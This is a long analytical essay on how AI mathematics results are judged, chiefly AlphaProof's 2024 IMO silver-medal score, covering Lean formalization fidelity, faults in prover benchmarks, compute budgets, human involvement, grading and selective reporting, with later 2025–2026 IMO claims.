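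The comparison works well for Problems 1 and 2, where the Lean version follows the English almost phrase by phrase, but less well for Problem 5. In Problem 5, a snail called Turbo has to cross a board of 2024 rows and 2023 columns, from the top row to the bottom. There is one hidden monster in every row except the first and last, and no column has more than one. Whenever Turbo meets a monster, it returns to the top row and starts a new attempt, remembering what it has learned. The task is to find the smallest number of attempts that is always enough if Turbo plans well.

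A child can understand this question, but a translator into Lean has to define a strategy as a rule that takes everything Turbo has learned so far and returns the next path. The translator must also define paths, what an attempt reveals, and what it means for a strategy to succeed within n attempts wherever the monsters are. Human contestants understand these notions without definitions, and a German or Korean translation leaves them as vague as they were. DeepMind's experts failed in their first attempts to formalize the problem and had no successful version within the first day.

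Myers knew the difficulty well, because he had written Lean statements of all the shortlisted problems outside geometry before the contest. In August 2024, he warned in Wieser's thread that a formal statement with no formalized solution has a significant chance of containing mistakes that formalizing one would have revealed. In September he named Problem 5 as one where such a mistake would be easy to make. His warning is plausible, because a reader may pass over a definition that looks right, but a proof has to use it. If the definition omits a case, some step of the known solution will fail or be suspiciously easy to prove.

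Myers completed a Lean solution of Problem 5 in November 2024. It was longer than any previous IMO solution in Mathlib's archive, and he found no mistakes in his original formal statement. This is about the best evidence of fidelity available, but it applies to Myers's statement, not DeepMind's. Wieser had said in September that DeepMind had its own versions of Problems 3 and 5 but had not released them. AlphaProof failed on both. Outsiders cannot rule out that an error made one of these versions unprovable, in which case the failure on it would not be evidence about AlphaProof's ability.

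The three solved problems leave much less room for doubt. DeepMind's formal statements of them have been public since July 2024. Myers wrote separate Lean versions for Mathlib, apparently without consulting DeepMind's, so a reader can compare the two.

DeepMind also tried its automatic translator on the contest problems as a side experiment. The translator correctly formalized Problems 1, 2 and 6, the same three that AlphaProof solved from the experts' versions. Translating by hand may therefore have made no difference to the score, but it removed the risk that a mistranslation would spoil an annual test.

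### Why training tolerates errors that a test cannot

That risk was considerable. Before the contest, Hubert and colleagues tested the translator on 50 IMO problems, and a panel of Lean experts judged 60 per cent of its translations correct. The rate was 81 per cent in algebra but only 33 per cent in combinatorics. The translator was too unreliable for setting an examination, but DeepMind used it to produce about 80 million training statements.

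In training, false statements such as the faulty claim about b² − 4b + 5 are useful too, because AlphaProof also learns from disproofs. A vacuous theorem wastes a little computing time, but AlphaProof always solves it, so the training program comes to select it less often. The team also made several translations of each problem, which raised the chance that at least one was right, and for training it hardly matters which one.

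A test score, by contrast, is a claim about the original problems. The score will be too low if a formal statement is false, because even a perfect prover can't prove it, and too high if a formal statement is so trivial that a poor prover can.

### Faults in published benchmarks

Developers of theorem provers mostly report their results on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of formal problems. Ammanamanchi and colleagues examined 13 released versions of five widely used Lean benchmarks, about 10,000 statements in all. They wrote programs that search for risky patterns, such as a division whose denominator might be 0. When a program finds such a pattern, it tries to prove that the pattern is harmless in its context, and reports the pattern if the proof attempt fails.

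There were 4,833 findings, but each is only a warning. When the researchers labelled 55 findings from one benchmark by hand, 42 were real problems. The same fault may also be counted several times, because seven of the 13 versions are variants of one benchmark, miniF2F, a set of 488 problems mostly from school competitions.

A firmer figure is the 398 findings for which the programs could certify a fault. Half of these are axioms: the files of DeepSeek's ProverBench declare 199 that a prover could simply cite. Most of the rest are statements with counterexamples or contradictory assumptions. FormalMath has 141 certified faults among its 5,560 problems, or about one in forty, and the versions of miniF2F each have between 0 and 13.

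These programs detect mechanical faults, but not that half of a question is missing. In a 1983 IMO problem, the solver must prove an inequality about the sides of a triangle and then find when equality holds. Several versions of miniF2F contain only the inequality. A 1981 problem defines a function f and requires the value of f(4, 1981), but the formal version requires a rule that leads from each value f(4, y) to the next. The number of unfaithful statements is therefore probably higher than the certified count.

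Errors in formal statements can lower or raise a prover's score. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 statements that were unprovable as written. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B then solved three of them and Kimina-Prover-8B solved two, where both had previously solved none. Pass rates fell when the researchers replaced weakened statements in ProofNet, a benchmark of undergraduate problems, with corrected ones. Twenty problems and two small provers are enough to show that both effects exist but not how large they are. Because the effects partly cancel, nobody can correct a published score by adding or subtracting a few points.

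This uncertainty affects the miniF2F and ProofNet scores that developers have published for provers such as DeepSeek-Prover-V2, Goedel-Prover-V2 and Kimina-Prover, particularly as papers often omit which version they used. It also affects comparisons with AlphaProof. Hubert and colleagues found disprovable statements and contradictory assumptions in miniF2F and corrected them before AlphaProof solved up to 99.6 per cent of its test problems. They list this result beside 88.9 per cent for DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and 80.7 per cent for Kimina-Prover, which those provers' developers had measured on their own versions, and they advise caution in comparing the scores. If ten of the 244 test problems in a version were unprovable, even a perfect prover could not score above 96 per cent on it. Part of AlphaProof's lead may therefore come from the corrections, though surely not all of it, because the lead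 was far larger on PutnamBench, where DeepMind recalculated the other provers' scores for the same set of problems.

### The theorem, the paper and the headline

Anyone can compare the Lean version of an IMO problem with its official wording. Research results have no such reference text, because the people who announce a theorem also choose how to state it. *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) therefore distinguishes the theorem encoded in Lean, the theorem published in the manuscript, and the achievement advertised to the public. The encoded and published theorems should mean the same thing. Deduction cannot show that the published theorem amounts to the advertised achievement, because that depends on the theorem's scope, earlier work and who deserves credit. For AlphaProof, the encoded theorems are in the three Lean files, the examination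 paper takes the place of the manuscript, and the advertised achievement is the silver-medal standard.

The distinction also helps when somebody claims that later work has confirmed a result. One of the theorems that OpenAI released in August 2026 gives infinitely many counterexamples to Connes's rigidity conjecture, which concerns whether certain groups can be recovered from algebras built from them. A separate paper by Zhou constructs one counterexample, a pair of groups. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that this pair is enough to refute the conjecture but does not confirm the infinite family.

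Sometimes the formal statement is weaker than the original problem. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe how this happened with Problem 124 from a list of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Nobody noticed that the formal statement was weaker than Erdős had intended until Aristotle, a prover built by the company Harmonic, found a trivial proof of it. A very short proof of a famous open problem is therefore a good reason to check the formal statement against the original.

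Anyone with Lean can check the encoded theorem's proof, and comparator can confirm that it proves a given challenge. Comparing the encoded theorem with the published one requires someone who reads Lean and knows the subject. Many people can do this for an olympiad problem, but perhaps only a handful can for a specialized research result. They should start from the original wording, since, as Myers warned, many collections of older IMO problems paraphrase it. Then they should follow each definition down to Mathlib and try extreme cases. For example, a problem from the 1991 Asian Pacific Mathematics Olympiad says that 997 points in the plane have at least 1991 different midpoints. An early Lean version did not require the points to be different. Trying the case where all 997 are in the same place reveals the error, because there is then only one midpoint.

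In a stronger check, a second person writes a formal statement without seeing the first and proves the two equivalent. Hubert and colleagues at DeepMind used a version of this check to train their translator. They had AlphaProof try to prove that a machine translation was equivalent to an expert's, and gave it little computing power for the task. This limit makes sense because any two theorems can be proved equivalent by proving each separately. An equivalence proof is therefore evidence of fidelity only if it is too simple to contain a solution of the problem.

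Language models can help identify formal statements that need checking. When Ammanamanchi and colleagues gave them 92 problems with known faults or corrections, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found 87 per cent of the errors, but only 30 per cent of the errors it reported were real. Newer models may well do better. Human experts also make mistakes when checking these statements. As an example of a missing hypothesis, Ammanamanchi and colleagues give a textbook exercise about linear maps whose Lean version omits the assumption that a vector space V is finite-dimensional. They call this assumption essential, but the result is true without it. The exercise asks for a subspace that meets the map's null space only in 0 and has the same image as V. Any complement of the null space has both properties, and the axiom of choice, one of Lean's three standard axioms, guarantees that a complement exists in every vector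 space. The Lean version differs from the book's, but it is a correct and more general theorem.

Judging the advertised achievement takes yet another kind of knowledge. For a research theorem, specialists have to say what was already known and how much the new result adds. Judging a medal score requires knowing the contest's rules and the conditions under which the systems worked.

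## Under what conditions was the medal score reached, and how much did people do?

DeepMind's phrase "silver-medal standard" compares its systems' 28 points with students' scores on the same six problems. The marks were on the same scale, but the working conditions were very different. The students had nine hours and worked by hand, while AlphaProof had up to three days on Google's hardware and used Lean to reject its mistakes.

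### The students' rules and the systems' rules

Terence Tao, a Fields Medal winner and former IMO gold medallist, described the restrictions on students at the IMO in July 2025. They work in two sessions of four and a half hours each, with only pen and paper. They may not talk to one another or to their team leader, but they can ask the invigilators to clarify the wording of a problem.

Google DeepMind gave an exact time only for the geometry problem, which AlphaGeometry 2 solved 19 seconds after receiving it in formal language. When a Lean user asked which problem the systems had solved within minutes, Kevin Buzzard named the geometry problem. The long running times were therefore AlphaProof's, and it earned 21 of the 28 points. A news agency report in The Standard, *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*, gives the time as two to three days. If AlphaProof finished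 none of its three proofs within the four and a half hours a student gets, the systems would have scored seven points in that time, enough for an honourable mention but not a medal.

AlphaProof could also check whether its proofs were correct. It could try any number of proof steps, and Lean rejected the invalid ones, so a wrong attempt used computing time but lost no points. A student must decide whether to trust a proof, and learns whether it was right only from the markers. In Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed*, the mathematician Emily Riehl makes a related point about later systems, many of which generate several solutions, grade them and keep the strongest. She compares this to several students working separately and then meeting to choose which solution to hand in. Students would probably score higher too if the rules allowed this.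 AlphaProof's advantage was greater still, because Lean checks proofs far more reliably than a model grades its own work.

Some of the differences favoured the students. They could write in ordinary language and leave out routine steps, and markers can award a few points for an unfinished argument. AlphaProof had to write proofs in which the kernel could check every step. But students have to handle all four subjects, while DeepMind sent the geometry problem to a separate program that only does geometry.

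Three minutes after Wieser told Lean users about the result, Buzzard asked about claiming a silver medal when the system had taken three days. He added that the students would no doubt have solved far more if they had been allowed three days. Wieser replied that a medal probably had other requirements, such as being human and under 20.

The reply is fair in that DeepMind claimed the level of a silver medallist and not a medal, but it doesn't address Buzzard's second remark. AlphaProof should be compared with students given three days for their problems, and nobody knows what such students would have scored. Buzzard nevertheless congratulated the team a few minutes later and wrote that the result "hammers" the previous state of the art.

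### One point short of gold

In 2024, DeepMind's systems scored 28 points, one short of the IMO's gold threshold. The IMO jury, made up mainly of the team leaders, sets the medal boundaries each year after seeing the scores. *IMO medal boundaries*, a history of the practice, explains that normally no more than half of the contestants receive medals, but that juries have sometimes exceeded half when the distribution of scores made this seem fairer. In 2024, 326 of 609 contestants won a medal, slightly more than half. A year later the gold threshold was 35, so the same score would have been seven points short of gold, though this would not necessarily mean that the systems were worse.

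The one-point gap also makes the result look closer to gold than it was. The systems earned full marks on four problems and nothing on the other two, for a total of 28. Without partial credit, the next possible score was 35. Thomas Hubert later said in a talk that AlphaProof had seemed close to an intermediate result on Problem 3 that might have been worth one point. The team let it run for an extra day to try for that point, without success. The point would have let DeepMind announce a gold-medal standard, even though AlphaProof would have been hardly any better at mathematics.

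### What the graders could judge

IMO scores are negotiated in a process called coordination, which *IMO 2024 and 2025* (vEnhance, 2025) describes. vEnhance is the online name of Evan Chen, who was a coordinator in both years. Before the exam, the organizers prepare a marking scheme for each problem, which fixes how many points typical kinds of progress are worth. After the exam, the leaders of each national team read their own students' solutions and discuss them with coordinators, most of whom come from the host country. The leaders argue for their students, so even a confused solution has at least one sympathetic reader.

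AlphaProof had no team leader. Google DeepMind wrote that Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers scored the solutions "according to the IMO's point-awarding rules". Both were former gold medallists, and Myers had helped to choose the problems, so they were highly qualified to score the solutions.

For AlphaProof's three problems, however, the graders had little to decide. If the kernel accepts a complete proof and the formal statement is faithful, there are no missing steps to deduct points for. The graders still had to decide whether a Lean file was an acceptable form of answer and whether the formal theorem covered everything the exam problem required. For the geometry problem, which Lean did not check, they also had to judge the argument itself.

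The solutions don't show how long the systems ran, how many chips they used or what the staff did in the meantime, so Gowers and Myers could learn this only from the team. Gowers was well informed, and his explanation of how the system chose its answers is useful, but he was passing on information without having supervised the attempt.

The IMO itself did not award the 28 points. Its organizers supplied the problems, and DeepMind thanked two members of the IMO Board for their support, but two individuals marked the solutions. *IMO 2025* (2025), a blog post by a problem-setter and grader at the 2025 contest, calls claims that AI solutions were "officially graded" misrepresentations at best, because consulting a couple of graders is very different from grading through channels that all the officials endorse. DeepMind's 2024 announcement avoided this misrepresentation, since it named the two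 graders and did not call their marking official.

### How the score depends on computing power

Running time alone does not measure how much computing a system did, because a company can use one chip or thousands. A better unit is the TPU-day, which is one day of work by one of Google's AI chips. Five hundred TPU-days could mean 500 chips working for one day or 250 chips working for two. TPU-hours and TPU-minutes work the same way. Luigi Massacci pointed out to other Lean users that Google can do far more computing in a given number of hours than an average mathematician with a laptop, and added that an answer is less useful if it arrives after the mathematician has retired.

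In the supplement to the *Nature* article, Hubert and colleagues report AlphaProof's solve rates (the percentages of problems for which it found a complete proof) at four budgets per problem. The first three columns below are for DeepMind's collection of formal IMO problems, and the last is for the geometry problems in a test set from the Putnam competition.

| Budget per problem | IMO algebra | IMO number theory | IMO combinatorics | Putnam geometry |
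|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 TPU-minutes | 44.8% | 38.6% | 11.2% | 4.3% |
| 12 TPU-hours | 53.1% | 61.3% | 13.5% | 39.5% |
| 50 TPU-days | 67.9% | 70.3% | 17.6% | 30.0% |
| 500 TPU-days | 72.6% | 75.7% | 20.3% | 35.0% |

The largest compute budget is 360,000 times the smallest. Over that range, the solve rate rises by more than half in algebra and almost doubles in number theory. Combinatorics also improves, but about four out of five problems remain unsolved even with 500 TPU-days per problem. The 2024 contest result fits this pattern, since AlphaProof solved all the algebra and number theory problems and none of the combinatorics problems. The same system would probably have scored lower on a contest with three combinatorics problems.

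More compute also brings diminishing returns. Going from 50 to 500 TPU-days adds only about five percentage points in algebra and number theory and fewer than three in combinatorics.

The amount of computing could change which medal a system wins. Besides the geometry problem, the 2024 contest had two algebra problems, two combinatorics problems and one number theory problem. At the rates in the table, a system with 2 TPU-minutes per problem would solve 1.5 of those five on average, and a system with 500 TPU-days per problem would solve 2.6. With seven points for each solved problem and another seven for the geometry, the averages are about 17 and 25 points. In 2024 a bronze medal required 16 points and a silver medal 22. This rough calculation suggests that in a typical year the system would have won bronze with the smaller amount of computing and silver with the larger. It treats the five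 problems as typical of past contests, which they may not have been, and luck could move an actual score well away from the average. Even so, we can learn rather little about such a system from a percentage or a medal unless we know how much computing it used.

The Putnam geometry score falls from 39.5 to 30 per cent between the second and third compute budgets and then only partly recovers, while scores in all the other Putnam subjects rise steadily. One likely reason is the small number of geometry problems. The round figures of 30 and 35 per cent would fit a set of 20, in which case the drop is about two problems. The method also changes between those budgets, from search with a fixed network at the two smaller ones to test-time reinforcement learning at the two larger ones, and the second method does not necessarily solve every problem that the first did.

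In 2024, before any of these figures were public, commentators had already noticed how much computing power the result required. Tao called it great work, but wrote that it needed "genuinely significant amounts of compute per problem" as well as human help with the formalization. He also warned against comparing it directly with NuminaMath, an open model that had just won a prize for solving competition problems. NuminaMath was fully automated and used orders of magnitude less computing power, but its problems were easier and required only a numerical answer, which it often found by writing a search program.

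### What people did during the run

The published proofs show very little of what people contributed. The most visible human contribution is the English commentary in the three Lean files. On the day of the announcement, Kevin Lacker asked whether the AI had written it. One of the Lean experts who had worked on the proofs answered that they had written it themselves, because the proofs "can be a bit annoying to understand otherwise". A reader who did not know about the experts could easily have thought AlphaProof wrote the commentary.

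Edits to a proof can be harder to spot than comments. In August 2024, David Renshaw published a video about Problem 2 that used a heavily cleaned-up version of AlphaProof's proof, and he openly said so. Lean would accept such a version as readily as the original, and without Renshaw's explanation it would make AlphaProof's proofs look much more elegant than they are. The strange syntax of DeepMind's files is some evidence that a machine found the steps, because a person who had written or tidied them would be very unlikely to have left an induction on the number 12 in place. The syntax does not show who started the machine, or how often.

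Somebody also had to decide how long AlphaProof should work on each problem and when to give up, and the proof files don't show those decisions. Extra time can only help the score, because a problem stays solved once Lean has accepted a proof and a failed attempt loses no points. Each extra hour is therefore another chance at seven points, whereas the students have to stop at a fixed time even if they are close to a solution. DeepMind's announcement did not mention a limit fixed in advance, and the extra day on Problem 3 suggests that the team decided as it went along. Outsiders know about that day only because Hubert talked about it. If the extra day had produced a proof, the file would have looked just like one that AlphaProof had produced in an hour.

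People translated the problems, assigned them to programs, kept the machines running and explained the results. None of these known interventions supplied a mathematical idea, and as far as anyone has reported, AlphaProof did the proving. The claim that the system did the work therefore seems sound, but it depends on the team's own account.

### Two gold medals in July 2025

OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced gold-medal scores at the next IMO, and this time their systems worked under conditions much closer to the students'. Alexander Wei of OpenAI wrote, in a statement reproduced in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, that an experimental language model had read the official problems and written its proofs in ordinary language, in two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or internet access. DeepMind's system also worked within the time limit and needed no manual translation.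 The software developer Simon Willison found this much more impressive than the silver medal of 2024. Each company reported solving five of the six problems and scoring 35 points, the minimum for gold.

Because the proofs were in ordinary language, no kernel had checked them, and the graders' judgement mattered much more than it had for AlphaProof. OpenAI chose its own graders, three former IMO medallists. The IMO does not publish its marking schemes, so they presumably graded without the official one. This matters mainly when a proof is unclear or has gaps. A reply to the online forum post *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* explains that a clean proof of the expected kind is quick to grade, while for a messy one graders must agree on how large a gap is and how many points to deduct.

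Ammon News' *Google clinches milestone gold at global math competition* reported that DeepMind had arranged with the IMO for coordinators to grade its solutions. Gregor Dolinar, the president of the IMO, confirmed the score. According to Popular Science's *Human teens beat AI at an international math competition*, he also said that the graders had found the solutions clear and mostly easy to follow. The evidence for DeepMind's marks is better than for OpenAI's, because the people who graded the students also graded DeepMind's solutions.

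The two claims were about equally hard to check in every other respect. Scientific American quotes Dolinar as saying that the IMO "cannot validate the methods", including the amount of computing power, any human involvement and whether the results could be reproduced. The time limit does not show how much computing power was used either. If the work can be divided evenly, 500 TPU-days fit into four and a half hours on about 2,700 chips. The two companies also prepared their systems differently. *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold* reports that DeepMind gave its model a curated collection of solutions and some general hints on how to approach IMO problems. An OpenAI researcher said that the company had trained on curated mathematical data but had not let the model look anything up during the test. Students also prepare with past solutions and advice, so neither practice is obviously unfair,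 but outsiders could not measure how much either had helped.

Outsiders could not repeat the tests because neither model was publicly available. Riehl reports that in a parallel trial on the same problems, none of the publicly available models tested (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4, DeepSeek R1 and two OpenAI models) produced a completely correct solution.

The timing of the announcements caused more anger than the grading. Accounts differ on whether OpenAI announced its result before the closing ceremony or right after it. DeepMind waited until the following Monday. Its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, wrote that the company had respected the IMO Board's request that AI laboratories wait until independent experts had verified the official results and the students had received their acclaim. A commenter on *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* had heard from a friend that the IMO asked the companies to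 wait a week after the ceremony. DeepMind did not wait that long either. The same comment quotes a coordinator as saying that the jury and coordinators generally thought OpenAI's behaviour "rude and inappropriate". *IMO 2025* complains that the media then focused on machines in a week that belonged to the students.

Most of this dispute is about manners, and it has no bearing on whether the proofs are correct. But it did affect the evidence for a few days, because when OpenAI made its announcement, the only people known to have marked its proofs were people it had picked.

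### Tao's argument about comparisons

Tao made a more general objection to the 2025 claims. He argued that an AI tool's capability varies by several orders of magnitude depending on the resources and assistance it receives and how its users report the results, though people tend to talk as if a task were either within AI's ability or beyond it. He used the IMO as an illustration because its rules are so strict.

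The illustration relaxes one rule at a time. The students might get the three days that DeepMind gave AlphaProof instead of four and a half hours. A team leader might rewrite the problems in a more convenient form. All six members of a team might work on the same problem and submit only their best solution, or submit nothing and not disclose that they had entered. In each case the students still write the whole proof themselves, but a team of ordinary contestants could win medals it would not have won under the usual rules.

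Tao's argument would apply in the same way to a human team, so one reader of the forum discussion was wrong to dismiss it as a new form of denial by someone who had earlier appreciated AI. Five correct proofs of difficult problems are still a considerable achievement under any rules, but they do not show that a system is better than a student with 34 points or another company's system with 28.

Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* argues that the scores do not show that language models writing ordinary prose had overtaken AlphaProof, although they scored 35 points in 2025 and AlphaProof scored 28 in 2024. The 2025 problems were unusually uneven in difficulty, and the new models failed on the hardest one, whereas AlphaProof's most notable success had been on a hard problem. Other entries in 2025 were more like AlphaProof. Riehl mentions that Harmonic posted formal proofs for five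 problems and that ByteDance reached a silver-medal score with four, but that both needed the problems in a suitable form and took days to solve them. Harmonic thus solved as many problems as OpenAI and DeepMind, but under conditions that resembled those of 2024.

*IMO 2025* proposes a remedy: an arbiter outside the companies should specify the conditions publicly and control the test.

### Full marks in 2026

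The arrangements at the 2026 IMO in Shanghai went some way towards this, at least as one participant described them. The Standard reports that two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, announced perfect scores, which only seven of the 666 human contestants achieved. According to Xiaohongshu, the companies received the problems after the students had taken the exam and had to submit solutions within a time limit. It also said that the rules prohibited human intervention during the test and that the IMO's organizers graded the solutions.

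These rules deal with several of the weaknesses of 2024. A fixed deadline removes the choice of when to stop, and a ban on intervention rules out help during the run. It is less clear how anyone enforced this ban when the companies ran their own machines. The description of the rules comes from a company with a result to advertise. The IMO's news items up to 24 July (IMO, 2026) include the opening and closing ceremonies and OpenAI's gift of ChatGPT subscriptions to gold medallists, but do not mention AI scores or grading.

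By then a perfect score had also become much less remarkable. The investor Deedy Das said that he had given the 2026 problems to four leading models and that all had scored 42. His test was no more controlled than the companies' own. But anyone who doubts the score of a publicly available model can give it the problems again, which nobody outside DeepMind could do with AlphaProof in 2024.

The International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence (IOAI), a separate contest for school students, has made this difference a rule. In its 2026 competition for AI models, it awards gold, silver and bronze certificates and marks the entries whose output process its jury has verified (IOAI, 2026). A model that the public cannot use receives a percentile for reference but no award. The public could not use AlphaProof in July 2024, so under this rule it could not have won a silver medal, whatever its score.

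## What do published successes show when the failures are not published?

When DeepMind announced in July 2024 that its AI had solved four contest problems, readers also knew about the two it hadn't solved, because the contest had six. Most announcements of mathematical results include only the proofs. Each valid proof settles its theorem, however many others the system failed to prove. But three proofs could come from five attempted problems or five thousand, so anyone deciding whether to use the system needs to know how many problems it attempted to work out how often it succeeds.

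### Four out of six

Even a complete record says little if it is short. Suppose that the six IMO problems were a fair sample, drawn at random from a large stock of similar problems, and that DeepMind's systems could solve a fixed share p of that stock. The chance of solving at least four of six is then

15p⁴(1 − p)² + 6p⁵(1 − p) + p⁶.

This probability is 2.5 per cent when p is about 0.22, so a system that solves only 22 per cent of such problems would match or beat DeepMind's four out of six about once in forty contests. A system that solves 96 per cent would solve four or fewer about as often. The range from 22 to 96 per cent is the exact 95 per cent confidence interval, so four successes in six are compatible both with a system that fails on three problems out of four and with one that hardly ever fails.

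AlphaProof's own record is shorter still, because AlphaGeometry 2 solved one of the four solved problems. AlphaProof solved three of the other five, which gives an interval of about 15 to 95 per cent for its success rate.

Both intervals assume that the problems are a random sample, but IMO organizers choose them to cover four subjects and a planned range of difficulty. The intervals also assume a single success rate, although AlphaProof is much weaker in combinatorics than in algebra and number theory.

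### A prover that fails 999 times in 1,000

A report that a system "solved" a problem can also leave out its failed attempts at that problem. If each attempt has a one in 1,000 chance of producing a correct proof, the chance that 3,000 independent attempts all fail is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. With 3,000 attempts, the system would therefore solve the problem about 95 per cent of the time, even though on average 999 of every 1,000 attempts fail.

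This works only with a reliable checker. The 3,000 attempts will contain about three correct proofs on average, and Lean can find them without anybody reading the rest. If the proofs were in ordinary language, somebody would have to read all 3,000. Lemmata, a blog about AI and mathematics, argues that after a thousand samples from a language model that writes prose, nobody would have a good way to tell whether 99.9 per cent or all of them were junk.

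A proof found after thousands of attempts is as good as any other, but the system that found it may well fail on a somewhat harder problem. If each attempt at that problem has a one in ten thousand chance of success, 3,000 attempts will solve it only 26 per cent of the time. The same increase in difficulty would barely affect a system that usually needs one or two attempts.

The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent, which favors the system. Attempts by the same neural network share its limitations. If a proof needs an idea that the network never generates, every attempt will fail, whether there are three thousand or three million.

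### The best of ten tests

A laboratory can also choose which test to report. If a system solves half of all problems of a certain kind, it has an 11 per cent chance of solving five or six problems on a six-problem test. If the laboratory gives it ten different tests of this length, the chance that it does so at least once is 69 per cent. On average, the best of the ten scores is 4.8 out of 6, or 80 per cent, although the system's true rate is 50 per cent. If the laboratory reports only the best score, the announcement can be accurate and still lead readers to overestimate the system.

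DeepMind's 2024 announcement is a mild case of selective reporting. The company gave the combined score of two systems, which was just short of a gold medal, but no score for a third system that reasoned in ordinary language.

Choosing among attempts has the same effect on a smaller scale. First Proof is a set of ten research problems that specialists assembled to test AI systems. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) covers an internal model's attempts at all ten, so the company did not pick the problems. For some of them, though, it submitted the attempt that people judged best out of a few. OpenAI disclosed this, so readers can allow for it. The submissions show what the model could do with a competent person choosing among its drafts, and a mathematician working alone on an unfamiliar subject might not choose as well.

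### What a fresh contest guards against

The IMO removes much of this freedom. Its organizers set the same six problems for every entrant, human or machine, so no laboratory can add an easy one or drop a hard one.

One kind of selection remains, because a laboratory can take the test privately and not report a bad result. No rule required DeepMind to announce its results in 2024, and if its systems had solved only one problem, we might never have heard about it. Each year's published scores therefore probably overstate how well the field as a whole performs, even if every score is accurate.

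New problems also protect against contamination, the presence of test problems or their solutions in a system's training data. A model trained on a large part of the web may have seen almost any old exam, so it may score well on one without being able to do the mathematics. Nobody could have trained AlphaProof on the 2024 problems before the organizers released them. A new problem can still resemble an old one, but this also helps the students taking the exam.

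AlphaProof ran for up to three days, which leaves a small gap in this protection because people discuss the solutions online soon after the contest. But its solution to Problem 6, the hardest of the contest, looked unlike any human solution that Lemmata's writer had seen, so copying would be a poor explanation for it.

Past IMO problems and the Putnam problems have no such protection. Their solutions are in books and on websites, and Mathlib's archive contains formal proofs of some IMO problems. A score on them needs further evidence: the cutoff date of the training data, a search of that data for the test problems and rewordings of them, or a comparison of results on problems from before and after that date. Memorization can raise a score substantially. A system that has memorized 30 problems of a 100-problem test and can solve 40 per cent of the others will score 58.

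If a system trained the way AlphaProof was has seen a test problem's formal statement in training, the test can be contaminated even if the training data did not include a solution. The system may already have used a great deal of computing on the problem and learned from its own success. Searching the training data for known solutions would not reveal this, so the search must also cover problem statements, in English and in Lean.

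### The problems AlphaProof missed

Because the IMO has a fixed list of problems, outsiders could study AlphaProof's failures along with its successes. Lemmata did so before the 2025 contest, using problems that can be paired by their difficulty for students. AlphaProof solved Problem 2 but not Problem 5, though both were of medium difficulty. Of two very hard problems, it solved Problem 6, which had five complete student solutions, but not Problem 3, which had eight.

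Problem 2 asks for which positive integers a and b the greatest common divisor of aⁿ + b and bⁿ + a is the same number g for all large n. The solution depends on one good idea, which is to look at remainders on division by ab + 1. This number has no factor in common with a or b, so by a theorem of Euler's there is an exponent m for which aᵐ and bᵐ both leave the remainder 1. If n is one less than a large multiple of m, then aⁿ behaves like 1/a, which is the same as −b because ab behaves like −1. So ab + 1 divides aⁿ + b and, for the same reason, bⁿ + a, which means it divides g. If n is instead a large multiple of m, the two expressions behave like 1 + b and 1 + a. Since ab + 1 must divide both, a and b must both be 1.

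AlphaProof found this argument, though it proved the two halves in the opposite order. Lemmata tried the problem on two language models of the time, o4-mini-high and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and neither solved it in about a dozen samples. When the blog's writer suggested working with ab + 1 and Euler's theorem, o4-mini-high produced a valid proof, while Gemini made little use of the hint. AlphaProof's advantage over o4-mini-high on this problem may therefore have been a single idea, which a system with unlimited checked attempts has many chances to find.

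Problem 6 concerns functions f where, for all x and y, either f(x + f(y)) = f(x) + y or f(f(x) + y) = x + f(y). The proof is long, and a person usually starts by proving general facts about f. Setting x and y to 0 gives f(f(0)) = f(0). It takes some work to show that f never takes the same value twice, which means f(0) must be 0. Setting y to −f(x) then gives f(−f(x)) = −x, so f takes every value. Each fact makes the next one easier to prove, and the second half of the proof needs all of them.

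As far as Lemmata could tell, AlphaProof proved no such general facts. It applied the two equations repeatedly, which split the problem into many cases, and settled each one. Lemmata calls this about as "low" a road as a solution could take. The proof is still correct, and nearly all the contestants failed to solve the problem, but a mathematician would learn little from it about why the result is true.

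AlphaProof made no progress on Problem 5, about the snail Turbo and 2022 hidden monsters, although the problem requires hardly any mathematical knowledge. The answer is three attempts, which surprises most people. One reader of the blog had spent a fair amount of time on the problem and was convinced that the answer was around 12. On the first attempt, Turbo walks along the second row until it meets that row's monster. The rest of the monster's column is safe, because no column has two monsters, and Turbo can get into it by stepping round the monster on the left or on the right. The monster in the third row can block only one of these two ways, so Turbo succeeds by the third attempt. If the first monster is at the edge of the board, Turbo needs a different manoeuvre. A person finds this strategy by drawing paths on a grid.

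Problem 3 starts with any finite list of positive integers and extends it forever. Each new number is how many times the previous number has appeared so far. Starting from a single 1, this gives 1, 1, 2, 1, 3, 1, 4, 1 and so on, with every second number equal to 1. The task is to prove that, for any starting list, the numbers in the odd places or those in the even places eventually repeat in a cycle. One former contestant's solution goes through six intermediate results, and nothing in the question suggests what they should be. Every solution Lemmata had seen uses an invented way of keeping track of the sequence, usually a diagram.

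The blog concludes that AlphaProof could find a single trick or work through a long calculation, but failed where a solver has to build an understanding of an unfamiliar object. This fits all four problems, but so do many other explanations, and both failures were in combinatorics. Hubert and colleagues later confirmed the weakness on a much larger set of old problems, but did not establish its cause. Their automatic translator was far less reliable in combinatorics than in algebra, so AlphaProof may have had worse practice material. Objects such as Turbo's strategies are also difficult to express in Lean, which may have contributed.

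The blog's writer also suspected that DeepMind's list of candidates might have lacked the right answer to Problem 5, but the later disclosures rule this out.

If DeepMind had published only its solutions, this analysis would not have been possible. Readers would have seen an elegant proof and an unwieldy one, with no reason to suspect a weakness in combinatorics.

### Ten results and a rumour

Unlike an exam, research mathematics has no fixed set of problems. A laboratory can choose among thousands of open problems, try as many as it likes and publish only the ones it solves.

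In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten new results found by an internal version of the company's next major model. It puts the cost of the tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) at roughly $2,000, based on OpenAI's prices for a model already on sale. Willison (2026), who read this as the price of each result, remarked that there was no information on how many problems OpenAI had spent $2,000 on without solving them.

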